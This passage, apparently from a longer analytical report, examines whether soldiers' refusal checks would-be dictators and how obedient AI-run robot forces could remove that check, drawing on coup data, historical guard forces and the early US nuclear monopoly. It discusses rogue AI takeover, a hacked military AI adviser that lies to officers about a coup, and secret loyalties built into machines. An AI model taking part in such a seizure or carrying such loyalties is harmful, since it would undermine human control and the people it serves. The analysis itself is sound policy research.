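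The number of troops also matters less for a human ruler than for a rogue system. A rogue system that controlled a few thousand robots would still face two million soldiers with every reason to fight it. A president with the same robots might need only to hold the capital while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, as it has in many coups. So the objection that a small automated force could be enough is much stronger against a claim that no ruler could use AI to seize power than against Steckler's claim about rogue machines.

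Other obstacles, such as robots' difficulty seeing through smoke, limited battery supplies and enemy jamming of drone links, would hinder a president as much as an AI system. But a head of government can weaken some barriers that a rogue system could not. In May 2025 a Pentagon memorandum cut the staff of the department's weapons-testing office by almost three quarters. The department could also rewrite its own rule that people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Torges points out, commanders have good reason to protect their forces against hackers and misaligned systems, which threaten their control, but they often resist safeguards that would limit what they can order.

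Slow automation also limits a rogue AI more than it limits a head of government. If people still fly the aircraft and guard the bases, a rogue AI has little to command, but a head of government has an army of people and can try to seize power with it. For a head of government, Steckler's evidence therefore shows only that soldiers will have to agree for some time yet. How often soldiers have refused in the past indicates how much protection this gives.

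## Do rulers need the cooperation of armed people?

Armed people can restrain a ruler by refusing to carry out an order or by fighting those who carry it out. The two have very different effects. Many coups have succeeded with only a few soldiers because the rest of the army neither helped nor resisted.

### What counts of coups can show

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides one of the most widely used lists of coups, with 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. It defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or civilian officials inside the state to remove the chief executive, and counts the attempt as a success if they held power for at least seven days. Other lists have different rules but give similar results. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has 443 successful coups and 352 failed attempts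 from 1945 to 2023, a success rate of about 56 percent.

About half of all coups fail, but this doesn't show that soldiers stop half of them, because plotters choose when to act and usually wait until they think they can win. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that the success rate therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept, and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. Suppose a plotter values success at *V* and counts failure, which may mean execution, as a loss of *L*. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must be greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*). If *L* equals *V*, the plotter will wait until the chance of success reaches one half.

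If soldiers became more likely to refuse, such plotters would launch fewer coups, but the coups they did launch would still succeed about half the time. This roughly fits the record, since attempts have become much rarer since the mid-1960s with no lasting fall in the success rate. Powell and Thyne pointed to a recent rise, with 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003 succeeding, but this could be chance. If each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about 12 percent of the time.

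The lists also miss many of the most important refusals. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression, and they discarded 167 reported coups because nobody had openly moved to take power. Some of these were presumably real plots that ended when an officer refused. They also removed 52 self-coups, in which leaders seized extra power, so their success rate doesn't apply to a president who already commands the army, the person many writers on AI fear most.

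### How a few soldiers can be enough

Davidson and colleagues cite three coups to argue that a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. By their account, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in 1963, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The first example is wrong, and the other two need some explanation.

Dahomey's president, General Christophe Soglo, had taken power in a coup. According to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1967), paratroop and armoured units put him and most senior officers under house arrest during the night of 16 to 17 December. The army's chief of staff had brought those units into Cotonou, the largest city, during a general strike shortly before. The whole army had only 800 men in 1963, according to Time's *Dahomey Sounds in the Night*, so 60 soldiers would have been about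 8 percent of it. They were also well armed and already in the city, and by morning few senior officers were free to organise a response. This fits Capozza's claim that numbers add nothing to a coup without weapons, command and proximity.

In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer who had briefly ruled the country in 1979, overthrew the elected president, Hilla Limann, on 31 December 1981. The magazine *Talking Drums* (1983) put the number of people who started the coup at about eight and blamed Limann for failing to mobilise the armed forces against them. Limann's government had received warnings of a plot but, according to the CIA's *Ghana* (1982), had been afraid to arrest Rawlings because he was popular.

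But other soldiers helped those few men take over the country. Early press reports described the men driving around the main barracks in Accra, the capital, and calling for support, with little success at first. They shot dead an officer who tried to reason with them. Soldiers began to join several hours later, when word spread that Rawlings was involved, and troops then seized the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station. Nearly a month later, CIA analysts described most of the military as apathetic. So perhaps ten men were enough to start the coup, but it succeeded because some others joined and hardly anyone fought back.

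The coup in Gabon in February 1964 failed. Soldiers arrested President Léon M'ba on the night of the 17th with few casualties and set up a provisional government. French troops returned him to office within about two days, well short of the seven days that Powell and Thyne require to count a coup as successful. The case still shows how a small force can be defeated. The 150 plotters faced little resistance from Gabon's own soldiers, but they could not hold out against an outside army that was willing to fight.

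### Why soldiers wait for each other

Davidson and colleagues list several reasons why other units might stay out of a coup, including fear of bloodshed, confusion, inertia and a belief that the coup is popular. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh focuses on what soldiers believe about each other. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a critical review of the book, Orbach (2017) explains that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined whichever side seemed likely to win.

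Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Suppose ten units are deciding whether to join a coup. The first will move whatever happens, the second will move once one other unit has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten end up joining. Now make the second unit slightly more cautious, so that it waits for two others. The first unit moves alone and nobody follows, although nine of the ten commanders have exactly the same attitudes as before. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain riots.)

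If an obedient machine force replaced that cautious second unit, the third commander would see two units moving, and all ten would join again. A machine force that always refused would stop even the original coup after one unit. An automated force could therefore change what human soldiers do even if it was far too small to defeat them.

If soldiers do what they expect other soldiers to do, plotters can succeed by controlling what soldiers hear. Singh thinks this is why plotters rush to the radio station, and why, in a good broadcast, they announce that the coup has already won and spend little time justifying it. He also finds that coups led by senior generals are more likely to succeed, since these leaders have more influence over what other officers believe. Davidson and colleagues imagine a modern version in which most of a country's officers use the same AI adviser. Plotters hack into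 it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. The soldiers in this scenario are all human and could refuse to cooperate, but each thinks refusing is pointless.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the opposition from the republic's parliament building. Singh argues that the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but that Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were weak and that their soldiers were deserting in large numbers. According to Orbach, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off the assault on parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed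 soon afterwards. Officers from Alpha, the KGB special forces unit assigned to the assault, later said that they had refused to take part.

It is hard to separate the refusals that happened from those the plotters only expected. The expectation alone might have been enough to make them cancel the attack, and it rested partly on exaggeration by Yeltsin's side. This is a rare recorded case of plotters cancelling an attack because they feared refusal. Plotters with obedient machines would not have worried about Yeltsin's claims of mass desertion.

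Orbach doubts that expectations explain as much as Singh believes. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth were in Ghana, and the eighth was the Soviet one. Orbach's own research covers a revolt in Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into the centre of the city and murdered several leading politicians. Some senior generals sympathised, and undecided officers were beginning to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Officers regarded him as divine, so even generals who supported the rebels could not openly resist him, and the revolt ended within days.

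In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and announced that they had won, which is much what plotters should do under Singh's theory. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free, and he addressed the country through a mobile phone while crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. These cases are consistent with the idea that soldiers watch each other. They also suggest that which side soldiers expect to win depends partly on beliefs about who has the right to give orders, and that civilians can influence those expectations.

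### Giving some soldiers a reason to fight

Rulers who fear their own armies often use counterbalancing, which means dividing armed force among rival organisations so that none can seize power alone. For example, a president might set up a militarised police force that answers to a different minister from the army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, examined this using 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries. She found that counterbalancing makes a coup less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers an incentive to resist, and less because plotters find it hard to coordinate across several organisations.

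This finding suggests that soldiers' consciences are not enough to stop most coups. If passive refusal were enough, a second armed force would add little. A second force helps because somebody may have to fight the plotters, and its members may fear losing their budget, their jobs or their lives if the plotters win. But counterbalancing can also provoke a coup, because officers may resent a new rival and move against the president before the new force becomes strong. Two forces that are both willing to fight can also turn a failed coup into a civil war.

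### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea provides the best recent evidence about a head of government who already commands the army. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon's attempt depended on preventing a vote. According to prosecutors, the operation used about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police.

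Most of these people obeyed at least some of their orders. Police closed the Assembly's gates, and many lawmakers had to climb over the fence. Special forces arrived by helicopter, broke windows and entered the building. Staff had piled furniture against the doors, and they sprayed the troops with fire extinguishers. The troops did not open fire. At about 1 a.m., with soldiers still inside, all 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. The motion needed 151 votes, so the soldiers could have blocked it by removing 40 lawmakers.

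Several officers had slowed the operation down. A colonel at the Capital Defense Command, which controls Seoul's restricted airspace, refused to let the helicopters enter it because nobody would explain their mission. Army headquarters eventually overruled him, but he had delayed the troops by about 40 minutes, while lawmakers and staff were reaching the building. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned him and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, which his troops never did. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, also of the Capital Defense Command, testified that he had been ordered to pull lawmakers out and had told reinforcements to stop before crossing a bridge near the Assembly. Counterintelligence troops sent to the election commission stayed away from its offices, and some passed the time in convenience stores.

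Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers and described martial law as a warning to the opposition. The Constitutional Court rejected his account, found that he had ordered the military to drag lawmakers out, and unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. It also found that the Assembly was able to end martial law quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. In February 2026 a trial court in Seoul convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

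The Constitutional Court's finding is unusually direct support for the view that soldiers' consent restrains rulers. But it doesn't show how much of the failure came from reluctance and how much from bad planning. Many soldiers learned their mission only on the way, and officers on trial had an obvious reason to emphasise their doubts. Few troops openly refused an order. Most asked questions, waited or did less than they could have, and this worked because the Assembly needed only two and a half hours.

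The president would probably have succeeded if his forces had been machines that obeyed him. They would have flown to the Assembly without waiting for an explanation and entered the chamber when he told them to. Machines that insisted on a lawful order might have stopped him even sooner than the soldiers did, but they would have had to recognise within minutes that a formal presidential declaration was unlawful, which several human generals failed or chose not to do.

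### Beijing, June 1989

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly attempts to bring down governments or expel occupiers. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. It also found that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. If that number compares odds, as such estimates usually do, it would correspond, for example, to a rise from a 10 percent chance of success to about 84 percent.

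The estimate may exaggerate the effect of defection. The officers Singh studied joined whichever side they expected to win, and soldiers facing a protest may do the same. If many defect because the government is already collapsing, their defection is partly a result of the campaign's success. The effect also depends on who defects and whether the government can replace them, as the Chinese government did in 1989.

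In May 1989, China's leaders decided to send troops into Beijing to end the student-led protests in Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, a leading force based near the capital, refused to lead his soldiers in. He told his superiors they could give the job to someone else, which they did. He was court-martialled and imprisoned.

The army's first attempt to enter the city failed anyway. When the government declared martial law on 20 May, crowds surrounded the army's trucks and talked to the soldiers, and the troops withdrew. But the leaders had time to try again, and they brought in well over 100,000 soldiers, many from distant provinces, with orders to reach the square whatever stood in their way. On the night of 3 June, troops from Xu's old army, now under other officers, shot their way along the main road from the west. Estimates of the number of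 people killed across the city range from a few hundred to several thousand.

Some units were less willing than others. The next morning, residents blocked the 28th Group Army on the same road, and its soldiers halted and abandoned dozens of armoured vehicles, which the crowd burned. By then other troops had cleared the square. Xu lost his career and his freedom for refusing. His refusal was much more open than anything the South Korean officers did, but it had far less effect.

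### Whether standing aside is a check

The difference between Seoul and Beijing suggests that refusal works best when the ruler can't replace those who refuse in time. China's leaders could dismiss a general, wait two weeks and choose among several armies. Yoon had a few hours and a limited number of troops near the Assembly, and a vote against him would remove any doubt that his orders were illegal. Refusal is also more likely when officers expect others to refuse, and when the institution they are protecting still functions and may later put them on trial. A ruler with obedient machines would always have a replacement ready, and the machines would obey regardless of what other units did or what a court might decide.

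Soldiers who merely stand aside stop a ruler only if the ruler needs them to act. Rulers need many people to act in order to govern, so a declared refusal can sometimes bring one down. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* recounts that President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines lost office in 2001, without a formal military intervention, after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders. In Dahomey and Ghana, however, the plotters needed most of the army only to stand aside, and by doing so it in effect helped them.

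Machines could let a ruler seize power even if soldiers did nothing to help. If Yoon had commanded a few hundred robots that could clear the chamber, the soldiers' hesitation would not have protected the Assembly. Passive refusal would stop protecting anyone once machines could do the few tasks on which a seizure of power depends. Soldiers could still stop the ruler, but they would have to attack, which is much more dangerous than delaying a helicopter and much harder to pass off as caution.

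It is uncertain whether soldiers would attack a ruler's automated force. Singh found that the two sides in a coup usually avoid heavy fighting because neither wants to start a civil war, and officers are often reluctant to fire on their own comrades. They might be readier to fire on machines. But the machines would lack this reluctance, and even an automated force too small to defeat the army might lead each unit to expect the others to stay in their barracks. Davidson and colleagues point out that a head of state might be able to block some military AI systems from intervening without being able to make them join a coup. In that case, part of the automated force would also stay out of the fighting, and the ruler would need even fewer machines that would take part.

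## Do specially loyal forces stay loyal?

Rulers who distrusted their ordinary soldiers have often built a separate force to obey only the ruler, and filled it with veterans, foreigners or slaves who depended on him. These forces are the closest historical precedents for machines loyal to one person. Most of the famous ones turned on their ruler, his heir or the government that had created them, though they are famous partly because they did so. The Swiss Guards stayed loyal to Louis XVI, and hundreds of them died defending his palace in Paris in 1792 after he had left it.

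### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models it as a simple game. A ruler decides how strong an army to give a general. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever holds power afterwards must face an outside threat, such as an invasion or a rebellion.

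Let *s* be the army's strength, compared with a palace guard of strength 1, and let *T* be the strength of the outside threat. The army defeats the guard with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the outside threat with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, loyal service is worth *b*, which is less than 1, and defeat is worth nothing. A coup also costs the general *c*, whether or not it succeeds. Loyalty is therefore worth *bs*/(*s* + *T*) on average, while a coup is worth *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*. Comparing the two, the general stays loyal only if

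*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

The table uses invented values of 0.5 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*.

| Army's strength | Chance that a coup defeats the guard | Smallest outside threat that keeps the general loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None needed |
| 2 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 80% | 8 |
| 9 | 90% | 27 |

A stronger army needs a stronger enemy to keep it loyal, because a general has little reason to seize a country that an invader will probably take from him. McMahon and Slantchev therefore reject the usual view that foreign threats cause coups by forcing rulers to build large armies. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always choose an army that will stay loyal, although it may be too weak to win the war. The risk of a coup arises when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. In the example, a ruler who expects a threat of 10 can safely build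 an army of strength 4, but if the general knows that the threat is only 2, he will attempt a coup.

Rulers can also buy loyalty. In the model in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010), a wealthy elite has three choices: do without a repressive army and accept democracy, pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them less and risk a coup. A new democracy that inherits a strong army can pay the soldiers now, but they don't believe its promises of future pay because they know it will cut the army as soon as it safely can. A foreign enemy helps here too, because a country that needs its army is more likely to keep paying it. *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (Meng and Paine) finds that regimes founded by rebels tend to last, and suggests that their leaders and commanders trust each other's promises after fighting a long war together.

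### Roman armies and their generals

By the first century BC, many Roman soldiers depended on their general for plunder, and for land when they retired. In 88 BC the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla was about to lead an army against Mithridates, a king in Asia Minor, when his opponents in Rome gave the command to his rival Gaius Marius. Appian writes in *Civil Wars* that the soldiers feared Marius would take other men and leave them without the plunder, so they told Sulla to lead them to Rome. All but one of his senior officers deserted him because they would not march against their own country, but six legions followed him and captured the city, the first time an army of Roman citizens had done so. Sulla later fought a civil war and made himself dictator.

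Julius Caesar took more trouble over his soldiers. He raised some legions at his own expense, called the men "comrades" and gave them weapons inlaid with silver and gold. Suetonius reports in *The Life of Julius Caesar* that Caesar gave every foot soldier in his veteran legions 24,000 sesterces, more than 25 years' basic pay. When Caesar started a civil war in 49 BC, only one officer, Titus Labienus, deserted him, according to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*, though Mommsen greatly admired Caesar.

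Two years later, some of the same veterans refused to sail to Africa, where an enemy army was gathering. They marched on Rome to demand back pay, discharge and the bonuses Caesar had promised, and the historian Stefan Chrissanthos judges that Caesar's survival was in doubt. Suetonius says that Caesar won back the Tenth Legion just by addressing the men as "citizens" instead of "soldiers". This mutiny fits poorly with McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which a dangerous enemy should have kept the army loyal. Here the enemy gave the soldiers bargaining power, because Caesar could not fight without them.

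Senators, not soldiers, assassinated Caesar in 44 BC. His 18-year-old adopted heir, Octavian, used Caesar's name and a lot of money to recruit many of the veterans, and eventually became the emperor Augustus. The armies had stayed fairly loyal to their generals, and together they had destroyed the republic.

### The guards who sold the throne

Augustus created the Praetorian Guard to protect himself and intimidate the Senate. According to Gibbon's *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, he gave the guards double pay but kept only three of their cohorts in Rome, so as not to alarm the public. Augustus's successor, Tiberius, brought them together in a fortified camp at the edge of the city. Gibbon called such guards "always necessary, but often fatal" to a despot, because serving close to the civil government showed them how weak it was.

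The emperor Caligula gave his guards personal reasons to hate him. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Caligula* that the emperor set their officers against each other with accusations and humiliated one of them, Cassius Chaerea, by giving him obscene watchwords. Chaerea and another officer led the group that stabbed Caligula to death in January AD 41. His German bodyguard stayed loyal but arrived too late to save him, and killed several of the assassins along with some innocent senators.

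After Caligula's assassination, the Senate wanted to restore the republic, but the guards carried his uncle Claudius to their camp and swore allegiance to him. Claudius promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, and Suetonius's *The Life of Claudius* calls him the first of the Caesars to buy the troops' loyalty. Later emperors had to make similar payments. *The Life of Domitian* says that after a provincial commander rebelled, Domitian forbade two legions to share a camp and limited how much each soldier could deposit at headquarters, because the savings of two legions in one place had tempted the rebel.

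In AD 193 the emperor Pertinax paid the guards the 12,000 sesterces each that he had promised, but he stopped them from plundering, and they suspected that he would take away their other privileges. Cassius Dio, a senator who lived through these events, writes in his *Roman History* that about 200 of them entered the palace with drawn swords. Dio thought Pertinax had enough men nearby to kill them, but Pertinax went out to reason with them instead, and nobody else in the guard stood in their way. They killed him after a reign of 87 days. Two candidates then bid for the throne at the guards' camp, until Didius Julianus raised the bid from 20,000 to 25,000 sesterces a man and became emperor.

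Julianus ruled for 66 days. Armies on the frontiers refused to accept the sale, and when Septimius Severus marched on Rome with one of them, the guards abandoned the emperor they had been paid to support. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler without a coup, by failing to defend him. Severus executed Pertinax's killers, disarmed the other guards and banished them from Rome. He then filled the guard with men from his own legions. The new guards and their successors killed several more emperors before Constantine dissolved the guard in 312.

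### Enslaved soldiers in Egypt and the Ottoman Empire

Some Muslim rulers tried to remove the competing loyalties that made soldiers unreliable. They bought boys from distant peoples, cut them off from their families, converted them to Islam and trained them for years. In Egypt these soldiers, called mamluks, were usually freed after their training, but they remained attached to the master who had raised them and to the comrades they had grown up with.

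Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large regiment of Turkish mamluks in the 1240s. They seem to have served him well until he died in 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt. His son Turanshah then promoted his own followers and threatened his father's men. In May 1250, less than a month after the Egyptians captured the French king and the danger had passed, the mamluks killed Turanshah. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The mamluks mostly kept their own freeborn sons out of the corps and went on buying boys. But each sultan's recruits were loyal to him, and his successor often had to fight them or buy them off.

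The Ottoman sultans had their own corps of enslaved infantry, the Janissaries. From the 14th century, officials took Christian boys from Balkan villages, converted them to Islam and trained them for the sultan's service. At first, serving Janissaries could not marry. The sultans gradually stopped enforcing this rule, and by the 17th century Janissaries had families, ran shops and enrolled their sons in the corps, so they had a lot to lose if a sultan replaced them.

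The teenage Ottoman sultan Osman II blamed the Janissaries, his own guards, for a disappointing war against Poland in 1621. When rumours spread the next year that he planned to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria, they deposed him, and his captors strangled him. Selim III did create a new army, and the Janissaries overthrew him in 1807. Mahmud II was more careful and spent years promoting sympathetic officers and winning over the artillery and the clergy. When the Janissaries revolted in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks in Istanbul. Thousands of Janissaries died, and Mahmud abolished the corps, 204 years after Osman's death.

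Soldiers who feared reform killed both Osman and Pertinax, which fits what Acemoglu and colleagues say about promises. A privileged force has most reason to strike when it expects to lose its privileges, and the ruler can't easily persuade it that it will keep them.

### The New Model Army and the law on standing armies

The English Parliament created the New Model Army in 1645 to fight King Charles I. Its soldiers had a national command and a promise of regular pay, and many had strong religious convictions. After they won the war, Parliament tried in 1647 to disband much of the army without paying the soldiers all it owed them. The regiments elected representatives, seized the king and occupied London. In December 1648 soldiers under Colonel Thomas Pride kept the army's opponents out of the House of Commons, and the remaining members put the king on trial and had him executed.

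Oliver Cromwell, the army's leading general, used musketeers to close what was left of Parliament in 1653 and became Lord Protector. His officers' opposition helped persuade him to refuse the crown in 1657. His son Richard, who had no military reputation, succeeded him the next year, but the army's leaders forced him out after about eight months. In 1660 General George Monck marched south from Scotland with his part of the army and opened the way for the monarchy's return.

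Many English people concluded that a permanent army was dangerous whoever commanded it, and James II's expansion of his army in the 1680s confirmed their fears. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The same year, after a regiment mutinied, Parliament passed a Mutiny Act that allowed courts martial to punish mutiny and desertion. The act expired after about seven months, and Parliament then renewed it, usually for a year at a time, until other legislation replaced it in 1879. A king who stopped calling Parliament would therefore lose his legal power to discipline soldiers, as well as the money to pay them.

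This meant that the person who commanded the soldiers had to keep asking other people for permission to maintain them. A coup was still physically possible. The army carried on when the Mutiny Act lapsed for more than three years from 1698.

Americans continued the argument a century later. An opponent of the proposed US Constitution, writing as "Brutus", warned in 1788 that armies under Caesar and Cromwell had destroyed free governments. The Constitution lets Congress raise armies but forbids it to fund them for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that this limit would force legislators to debate the army regularly, and that building one large enough to threaten liberty would take a conspiracy lasting years.

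The two-year limit might do much less to restrain an army of machines. In 1904 the Justice Department concluded that the limit covered raising and supporting troops but not the equipment they used, and in 1948 the department applied the same reasoning to aircraft. If a robot soldier counts as equipment, Congress could pay for it many years in advance. The government would still need money for power, repairs and software, which Congress could choose to grant for only a year or two at a time.

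### A company with its own army

By the early 19th century the East India Company, a British trading company, had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. It kept them with regular pay, pensions and some respect for their religious customs. Its army never threatened the government in London, which was half a world away. But it conquered much of India, sometimes in wars that the company's directors had not wanted.

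In the 1850s the company cut some of its soldiers' privileges and annexed Awadh, the home of many men in its Bengal army. A rumour in 1857 that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims, helped set off a mutiny across most of that army. The company's separate Madras and Bombay armies stayed largely loyal. British forces and their Indian allies brutally put down the revolt, and in 1858 Parliament took India and the army away from the company. Thousands of the company's European soldiers then demanded a discharge because nobody had asked whether they wanted to serve the Crown. A government that took over a company's robots would not have this problem, provided the company also handed over real control of their software.

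### Machines without ambitions

Machines have no pay, families or ambitions by default, so the dilemma might not apply to them. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would like to rule. A machine that gains nothing by ruling has no reason to attempt a coup, however strong it is. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume argued that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Gibbon similarly thought that no weapon could let one man hold down a hundred others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build drones and robots that follow orders "with total loyalty", in which case both claims could stop being true.

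But the people who build and maintain the machines do have wages, families and ambitions. With one of them in the general's place, the dilemma returns, perhaps in a worse form. A general has to sound out other officers, but an engineer with enough access might need only a few accomplices or a secret loyalty built into the machines. If this lowered the cost of a coup from 0.1 to 0.02 in the earlier example, keeping the plotter loyal with an army of strength 4 would take an outside threat of 56 instead of 8. The engineer might also know better than the ruler how serious the threat was, if the ruler relied on the same systems for intelligence.

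A ruler could respond by watching a few hundred engineers far more closely than any emperor could watch 10,000 guards, and by ensuring that no one could change the software alone. Mahmud II needed years to prepare his move against the Janissaries, but a ruler could dismiss a team of engineers in an afternoon if others could do their work. But the ruler still has to trust somebody to check the software, and may not be able to judge the result.

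If the engineers work for a company, that company would be more like the East India Company than the Praetorians. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) observes that the state is legally accountable for military action but increasingly relies on businesses for models, computing power and interfaces. A supplier that expects to lose its contract has some of the same motives as soldiers who expect to lose their jobs. Anthropic fought its dispute with the Pentagon in court, but its models didn't control the army.

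*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a machine can only simulate loyalty and may develop in ways its rulers can neither predict nor punish. But a ruler doesn't need sincere devotion. The guards who installed Julianus despised him, and he would have been content with their obedience. The argument about punishment is stronger. A Roman emperor could pay restless soldiers or execute the ringleaders, but those methods might not work on a misaligned machine pursuing a goal its ruler had not intended.

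Machines would probably differ most from these earlier forces when a ruler died. Al-Salih's mamluks killed his son, and Cromwell's officers abandoned Cromwell's son. Octavian kept many of Caesar's veterans, but he had to pay them and compete with other commanders for them. A machine could serve an heir as readily as the previous ruler, if that ruler had arranged it. Otherwise, it might obey whoever got the access codes first.

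## Does a monopoly of force last?

A machine force that obeyed each heir as readily as it had obeyed the founder would remove one common reason regimes fall. For lock-in, the regime would also have to survive every other threat for a very long time. No government has done this, so the evidence comes from partial cases. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not come to rule the world. The Tokugawa shoguns controlled Japan for more than 250 years with weapons that were ordinary for their time.

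### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test on 29 August 1949. This monopoly may not have been a decisive strategic advantage, because the arsenal was tiny for most of those years. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the totals.

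| Year | Weapons in the US stockpile | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Some reference works give higher numbers. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 weapons for 1945 and 235 for 1949, but the declassified figures come from the government's own records.

Even the lower totals overstate what the United States could have done with its bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that President Harry Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947. Planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the armed forces had no teams to assemble the few that existed. Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) reports that the new Strategic Air Command had only 22 bombers that year that could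 carry an atomic bomb. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs and told few officers what the weapons could do.

The war plans assumed a much larger force than the United States had. One plan, Broiler, called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. It assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, but only about 50 existed in June 1948. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions because their B-29s lacked the range to return, and they might not have found their targets. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and got much of its information by interviewing German and Japanese veterans who had fought there.

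The Soviet Union could also have hit back without an atomic bomb, so the US monopoly on that weapon gave it much less than a decisive share of military force. In 1948 the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, with another 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 in the West. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make people more willing to fight (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

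Threats achieved little either. In September 1945 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, reportedly warned the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he might "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". The Soviet Union then imposed communist governments across much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin while the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

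American officials also offered to hand the technology to an international body. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the materials, plants and processes needed to make bombs. It would rely more on doing the dangerous work itself than on inspecting other people's work. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Bernard Baruch, the presidential adviser who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no country could veto.

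The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban nuclear weapons first and only then discuss how to verify the ban. He also wanted the Soviet Union to keep its veto. Either order left one side exposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

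Neither side changed its position. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan from taking effect.

A better compromise on the order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses documents from Stalin's files showing that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to win the AI race and then offer China a deal could meet the same suspicion.

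### Proposals for preventive war

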